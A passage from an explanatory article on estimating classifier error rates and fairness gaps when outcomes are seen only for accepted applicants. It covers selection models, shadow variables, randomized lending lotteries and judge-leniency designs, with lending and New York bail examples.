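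This version of their method measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. The missing outcomes don't affect demographic parity, which makes the problem easier, but the result does not cover gaps in TPR or FPR. The method also requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for every set of features.

### Selection models

Many analysts want a single number instead of a range, and models inspired by Heckman's work on sample selection provide one. For lending, such a model has two equations, each of which adds an unrecorded part to a score based on recorded features. The lender accepts the applicant if the first total is above zero, and the applicant repays if the second is. The two unrecorded parts follow a joint normal distribution, and their correlation measures how much the lender knew about repayment that the file doesn't show. If the correlation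 is zero, the model reduces to selection on recorded features.

The file alone does not determine this correlation. For group A it gives four numbers: the acceptance rates of high and low applicants, and the repayment rates of those accepted. The model has five unknowns: an acceptance level and a repayment level for each kind of applicant, and the correlation, so any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 fits the file perfectly. The TPR is 0.60 if the correlation is 0, and about 0.70 if it is 0.5.

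With more features, the analyst can get a unique answer by assuming that each one has a linear effect on the totals. The estimated correlation then depends on the exact shape of the normal curve, and nobody can check whether that shape is right for refused applicants. A more convincing solution is to use a variable that affected acceptance but not repayment, such as which officer happened to handle the application.

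### Shadow variables

A shadow variable, by contrast, predicts repayment but had no effect on acceptance among people with the same repayment outcome and the same other features.

Suppose that, among accepted applicants with some set of features, 80% of those who repaid their loans also paid their phone bills on time, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. If phone bills are a valid shadow variable, the same percentages hold among refused applicants. The lender finds that 45% of the refused applicants paid their phone bills on time. If a share s of them would have repaid the loan, then

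0.8 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.45

so s is 30%. The lender has learned how people it never lent to would have behaved, even if its officers used unrecorded information.

The method needs a variable that predicts repayment well. If the two percentages were 52% and 50%, instead of 80% and 30%, an error of one percentage point in the share of refused applicants who pay on time would change s by 50 points instead of 2. In one simulation in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026), the shadow variable had a correlation of only 0.05 with the part of the outcome that other features left unexplained. With 8,000 records, a procedure whose 95% confidence sets had the right coverage produced a bounded set in 7% of samples. In the rest, the data could not rule out arbitrarily strong dependence of acceptance on the outcome in at least one direction.

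### A German bank's applications

Bücker then returned to data from a German bank that he and two colleagues had analysed in 2013. The bank recorded 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. In the 2013 study, they estimated how strongly acceptance depended on repayment itself, using months at the current address as the shadow variable. The choice looked sensible because, of the 13 characteristics in the bank's scorecard, this one had the least significant effect on acceptance (p = 0.939).

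The reanalysis reproduced the published acceptance model to three decimal places, then tested whether time at an address predicts default, which the original had not done. Time at an address hardly predicts default, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a common minimum of 10.

The published estimate implies that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same recorded features. In the reanalysis, the 95% range for this figure is 1.6 to about 630,000, so the bank's decisions could have been anywhere from barely selective to almost perfectly selective. The 99% range has no lower limit. Bücker warns that the 95% range may not have its stated coverage.

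None of the other characteristics would have worked. Four of the 13 had no detectable effect on acceptance, but none of those four predicted default well enough. The credit bureau score predicted default, with a statistic of 16.8, but it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance. At the American lender Lending Club, which had 1.8 million applications in 2014, none of the six characteristics tested was usable either.

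Bücker argues that this follows from how lenders build their scores. A lender that builds the best score it can will use any characteristic that helps predict repayment. If a characteristic affects the score, it affects acceptance, so it can't be a shadow variable. If the score leaves a characteristic out, it added nothing to the prediction. Limiting how much the score uses a characteristic doesn't help either. In a simulation that reduced how much of a characteristic's effect the score could capture, the balance between the characteristic's predictive power and its influence on acceptance barely changed until the score could capture none of the effect.

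The argument has some exceptions. A scorecard that only adds up points may miss a characteristic whose middle values are the riskiest, and a lender that scores applicants for one outcome may ignore characteristics that predict another. Information collected later might also qualify, because the argument covers only what the lender could have put in its score. But the analyst would still have to assume that this information was unrelated to whatever else influenced the officers.

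Without a shadow variable, Bücker assumed only that, among the 5,908 applicants who were already customers, good applicants were up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same recorded features. Nine coefficients in the repayment model had been statistically significant among accepted applicants. Under this assumption, the estimated ranges for five of them still excluded zero. After allowing for sampling error, only the range for the worst class of credit bureau score did.

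## Using chance differences in who was accepted

The methods so far use only the outcomes the past lender collected. A lender can also collect new ones by lending to a random selection of the people it would normally refuse. Courts and banks sometimes create a weaker form of this random selection by accident, when chance decides whether a strict or a lenient official handles a case.

### A lottery among refused applicants

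The past lender refused 14,000 applicants in group B. Suppose it now draws 2% of them at random and gives each one a loan. On average the lottery turns out like this:

| | Refused | Drawn | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,200 | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| Low | 10,800 | 216 | 72 | 144 |
| Total | 14,000 | 280 | 120 | 160 |

Three quarters of the high applicants in the draw repay, so the lender estimates that 2,400 of the 3,200 it refused would have repaid. A third of the low ones repay, which gives 3,600 of 10,800. Its records already contain 3,600 high repayers and 400 low ones, so the estimated TPR is

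(3,600 + 2,400) / (3,600 + 2,400 + 400 + 3,600) = 0.60

with a standard error of about 2 points. (If the lender simply counted everyone in the draw as 50 people, instead of scaling up high and low applicants separately, the standard error would be nearly 3 points.)

A lottery among refused applicants works whatever the loan officers knew. They may have refused people for reasons that appear in no file, but the draw doesn't depend on those reasons, so the people drawn resemble the other refused applicants in unrecorded ways too. For example, Group A's file was consistent with a true TPR of either 0.60 or 0.68, depending on how good the officers were at spotting bad risks in interviews. A 2% lottery among the 7,200 refused low applicants would distinguish the two. Of the 144 people drawn, about 48 would repay if the TPR were 0.60 and about 24 if it were 0.68, and chance would rarely hide a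 difference that large.

The lottery adds 160 defaults in group B to the 2,000 that the lender already had among its 6,000 borrowers there. Smaller lottery loans would reduce the losses, but they would also be easier to repay, so the lottery would measure a different outcome. A better way to save money is to give the riskiest applicants a lower chance of being drawn. Weighting by those chances keeps the estimate valid, though less precise.

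The lottery is easier to defend than an experiment that refuses people at random, because applicants who would have got a loan anyway still get one. But more than half of the people it selects default, compared with a third of the lender's usual borrowers in group B, and a default can leave someone with debts and a damaged credit record. A bail lottery would be harder to defend, because other people bear part of the risk when a court releases a defendant.

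Confining the lottery to borderline cases would cost lenders less, but they would learn nothing from it about applicants further below the line, and there can be a great many of them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made to Lending Club in 2012. About 46% came from people with credit scores below 660, and the lender funded none of them, so the records contain no chance variation in acceptance among such applicants.

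### A lender that accepted people without scoring them

Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, ran something like this lottery. It accepted 1,967 applicants without scoring them, including people it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the usual way. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample resembles its usual applicants, these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind.

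Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on normally accepted loans and tried to predict its performance on the random sample, where its AUC was about 0.80. Estimates based only on accepted borrowers were typically off by 0.12. Reweighting those borrowers to resemble all applicants did no better, with a typical error of 0.13. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so selection on recorded features is plausible. But the file has 2,409 features, which makes good weights hard to estimate, and overlap may have failed.

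A third method did much better, with an error of only 0.01. Like multiple imputation, it filled in the refused applicants' outcomes with repeated random draws, in this case based on an existing credit score. The method depends on that score being roughly accurate for people the lender refused. It evidently was at Monedo, but nobody could have known that without the random sample.

The study reports overall performance but not error rates by group, so it can't show how wrong a fairness audit would have been. It does suggest that lenders have a commercial reason to want accurate estimates. In a simulation of small loans, choosing the acceptance rate with the third method instead of the usual ones raised profit by about 8%. Comparable data are very rare. The only earlier studies with a similar sample that Kozodoi and colleagues know of are by Banasik and Crook, who published the first with Thomas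 in 2003.

### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Many courts assign judges to cases by rota, and judges differ in how many defendants they release. If the rota is unrelated to the defendants, strict and lenient judges see the same mix of people, even in traits missing from the case files. Any difference in outcomes among the defendants they release then comes from how the judges decided.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues, in the 2018 journal version of their bail paper, used these chance differences to compare algorithms with judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They knew the outcomes of everyone left, so they could compare misconduct under the algorithm with misconduct under the stricter judge. This method tests an algorithm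 that releases fewer people than the lenient judges did, but it doesn't give error rates over all defendants, because even the most lenient judges jailed some.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extended the comparison in the other direction, towards a judge who releases everyone. Their first step reduces each group's error rates to two unknown averages. In the notation used here, let m be the share of the group with Y = 1, and k the share who have Y = 1 and whom the classifier also approves. If A is the share the classifier approves, then

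TPR = k / m

FPR = (A − k) / (1 − m)

Anyone who has the features of all applicants can calculate A directly. That leaves two averages to estimate for each group, m and k, or four when comparing two groups.

The second step estimates these averages. Suppose three loan officers handle randomly assigned applicants from group B, with these invented results:

| Officer's acceptance rate | Accepted applicants who repay | Accepted applicants who repay and whom the classifier approves |
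|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 39% |
| 80% | 58% | 36% |
| 90% | 54% | 33% |
| **100% (extending the trend)** | **50%** | **30%** |

Out of every 100 applicants, the strictest officer accepts 43.4 who repay, the middle one 46.4 and the most lenient 48.6. The middle officer's ten extra acceptances therefore add 3 repayers, and the most lenient officer's next ten add 2.2. If that trend continues, the last ten applicants include about 1.4 repayers, for a total of 50. So m is 0.50 and k is 0.30. The classifier approves 40% of the group, so its TPR is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 and its FPR is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, which are the true values. The calculation does not depend on how much unrecorded information the officers used.

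### What the method assumes

The assignment of cases to decision-makers must be as good as random. New York rotates its bail judges through shifts in five county courthouses, so Arnold and colleagues compare defendants who appeared in the same court at around the same time. In the longer 2020 version of the paper, they check whether the more lenient judges saw different kinds of defendants. The differences were tiny and not jointly statistically significant (p = 0.11). This check covers only recorded characteristics, but a rota that balances those would probably balance the others too.

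The decision-maker must also affect the outcome only through the decision to accept. This condition may not hold. About 14% of the released defendants in New York had posted money bail, and a judge who demands money may change whether the defendant returns to court. A loan officer who both decides on the application and sets the interest rate would cause the same problem.

The last assumption is that the trend continues up to an acceptance rate of 100%. In the example, the most lenient officer accepts 90% of applicants, so m must lie between 0.486 (if none of the rest would repay) and 0.586 (if all of them would). If the most lenient officer accepted only 30%, the range would be 70 points wide, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the line. Some judges in New York released 85% of defendants or more.

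Studies that use randomly assigned judges often assume that a lenient judge would release every defendant whom a strict judge releases. This assumption fails when judges weigh evidence differently. Arnold and colleagues don't need it, or a model of how judges decide, because they assume only that the averages follow a smooth trend.

This method requires decision-makers who differ. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, could study a high-cost British lender because loan examiners decided on its applications. They asked whether the lender was biased against applicants at the margin of acceptance, so they did not need to extend the trend to people whom every examiner would refuse. Where one scorecard determines every decision, as at Monedo, there are no examiners to compare.

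### The New York results

Arnold and colleagues analysed 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 73% of the defendants. Here Y = 1 means that a defendant, if released, would neither miss a court date nor be arrested for a new crime.

Among released defendants, 26.6% of white and 33.2% of Black defendants missed court or were rearrested. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives estimates of 34.6% and 43.6%. If these estimates are right, around 61% of the jailed white defendants and 67% of the jailed Black defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released.

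The classifier was a machine learning model trained on released defendants. Its features did not include race, and it was set to recommend releasing 73% of defendants. On average, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The gap without taking misconduct potential into account was 10.4 points. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk assessment tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

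The 7.9-point disparity is an average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, weighted by how many defendants have each outcome. The published averages imply TPRs of about 85% for white and 83% for Black defendants, and FPRs of about 65% and 49%. Most of the disparity is therefore among defendants who would miss court or be rearrested. At this release rate, only the FPR gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Arnold and colleagues point out that an audit that checked only for equal opportunity might have missed the problem.

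The separate gaps are much less certain than their average. Arnold and colleagues extended the trends in three ways: with a straight line, with a curve, and with a flexible line that relies mostly on the more lenient judges, which gave the 7.9. Applying their formulas to the rounded averages they report for each version gives the following gaps, in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning a higher rate for white defendants:

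| How the trend is extended | TPR gap | FPR gap | Reported average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.5 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Curve | −2.3 | 26.8 | 8.0 |
| Flexible line | 2.5 | 16.5 | 7.9 |

The average hardly changes, so the evidence that the algorithm favoured white defendants overall is quite strong. But the TPR gap changes sign, so the data provide little evidence on whether the algorithm violated equal opportunity.

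### Why the naive estimate came so close

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the average gap from released defendants alone. It was 1.2 points lower than the corrected gap, a marginally significant difference. They concluded that selective labels could introduce only a little bias in this setting.

New York's high release rate is only a partial explanation. The estimates imply that judges released 82% of the Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, so the naive TPR for Black defendants had to be between about 79% and 100%, against a true rate of 83%. But judges released only 53% of the Black defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested, so the naive FPR could have been anywhere from 3% to 92%, against a true rate of 49%. If it was nearly right, that must be because judges and the algorithm disagreed enough about which of these defendants to release for the selection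 ratio to be close to 1.

The small difference may also reflect how the average is weighted. The naive version weights the two gaps using the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested (30%) instead of the estimated share among all defendants (39%). That gives less weight to the larger FPR gap. Applying the released defendants' weights to the corrected gaps of 2.5 and 16.5 points gives 6.7, which is exactly 1.2 points below 7.9. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the naive TPR and FPR gaps were both about right or their errors happened to cancel.

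We should not expect the same at a lender like Monedo, which accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. Selection can distort the rates much more there, and correcting them would mean extrapolating the trend across loan officers much further. The method is most trustworthy where acceptance rates are high, which is also where selection can bias the naive rates least.

### Building an algorithm from the same data

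Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used differences between New York's judges to build a risk score as well as to check one. They start by observing that a score can differ between groups only if its inputs do. Black defendants in New York were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so a score that counts such convictions against people will rate Black defendants as riskier than equally risky white ones.

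The remedy is to measure, for each input, the racial difference that remains among people with the same outcome, and subtract it from that input before fitting the score. This requires knowing the average outcome among all defendants and how the outcome varies with race and with each input. Arnold and colleagues estimate these by extending trends across judges, as before.

According to the 2024 manuscript, a conventional score trained on released defendants rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new score removed this gap and reduced the mean squared error of its predictions by 12.1%. All of the gain in accuracy came from correcting for selection, which alone cut the error by about 12.5% but left the racial gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The error figures rely on the same extended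 trends as the score, so they are only as reliable as the extrapolation.

The method explicitly uses race to adjust the inputs, and Arnold and colleagues say its legal standing in the United States is unclear. A conventional score may expose its user to claims of disparate impact because it rates equally risky people differently. The adjusted score avoids that but may expose the user to claims of disparate treatment.

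### When the classifier decides whose outcomes come next

The checks so far used records of other people's decisions. Once a lender adopts the classifier, its own approvals determine which outcomes the lender sees. Loan officers no longer make different decisions about similar applicants, so the chance variation that the New York studies rely on disappears. The naive TPR gap is then always zero, so the lender can't use it to detect a real gap.

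Retraining on the new loans can make the model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of retraining can produce a model as far from the right one as the set of possible models allows. In their example, every applicant would repay. One feature equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. An applicant's score is this feature multiplied by a weight of zero or more, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is zero or more.

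If the lender could see every outcome, the best weight would be zero and everyone would get a loan. But as soon as the weight is slightly positive, the lender accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight up to its maximum, and the model classifies the other 90% as bad risks with steadily increasing confidence. Its actual true positive rate is 10%, but the measured rate is 100%. The lender can never discover the error from its own records, because it never lends to the other 90%.

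In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, Valdrighi and colleagues found that a method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost exactly as badly as one that used only accepted applicants from the latest round. A doubly robust method did worse and never stabilised, possibly because a fixed cutoff violates the overlap assumption it needs. Their own method, which came close to a model with access to every outcome, assigns each refused applicant a range of repayment probabilities based on a limit on how fast repayment can change between similar credit scores. When the cutoff is fixed, this limit can't be learned from accepted applicants alone. When they estimate the limit rather than assume it, they use a small set of applicants accepted at random.

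A lender can avoid this bias by continuing to accept a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it uses the classifier from the running example, which accepts all 8,000 high applicants in group B and refuses all 12,000 low ones. A 2% lottery among the refused would draw 240 people, of whom about 80 would repay. Scaled up by 50, they represent 4,000 repayers, so the estimated TPR is 6,000/10,000 = 0.60. The lottery would again lead to about 160 defaults, and the standard error is again about 2 points. The lender has to record who was accepted by lottery, because counting them like other borrowers, without scaling up, would give a TPR of 6,000/6,080, or 0.99.

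Running the lottery once isn't enough if applicants change. Borrowers who repay build better credit histories, those who default damage theirs, and some people adapt their applications to the new rule, so data from last year's lottery describe only last year's applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues argued in 2020 that even when the population stays the same, a decision-maker must sometimes accept applicants it is unsure about, since otherwise it can settle on a poor policy and never collect the data that would improve it.

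It is less clear how much randomness is needed. In their study of long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues trained a lending policy that gave every applicant some chance of a loan, and its true TPR gap averaged 3 points. When they instead refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of a loan and left only the other decisions to a random draw, the gap rose to 5 points, but the lender earned about a third more. The simulation described each applicant by a single credit score from 1 to 10, and a higher score always meant a better chance of repayment, so a model could make a reasonable guess about the people it never accepted. A lender with hundreds of features and no such guarantee would take a bigger risk by refusing anyone outright.
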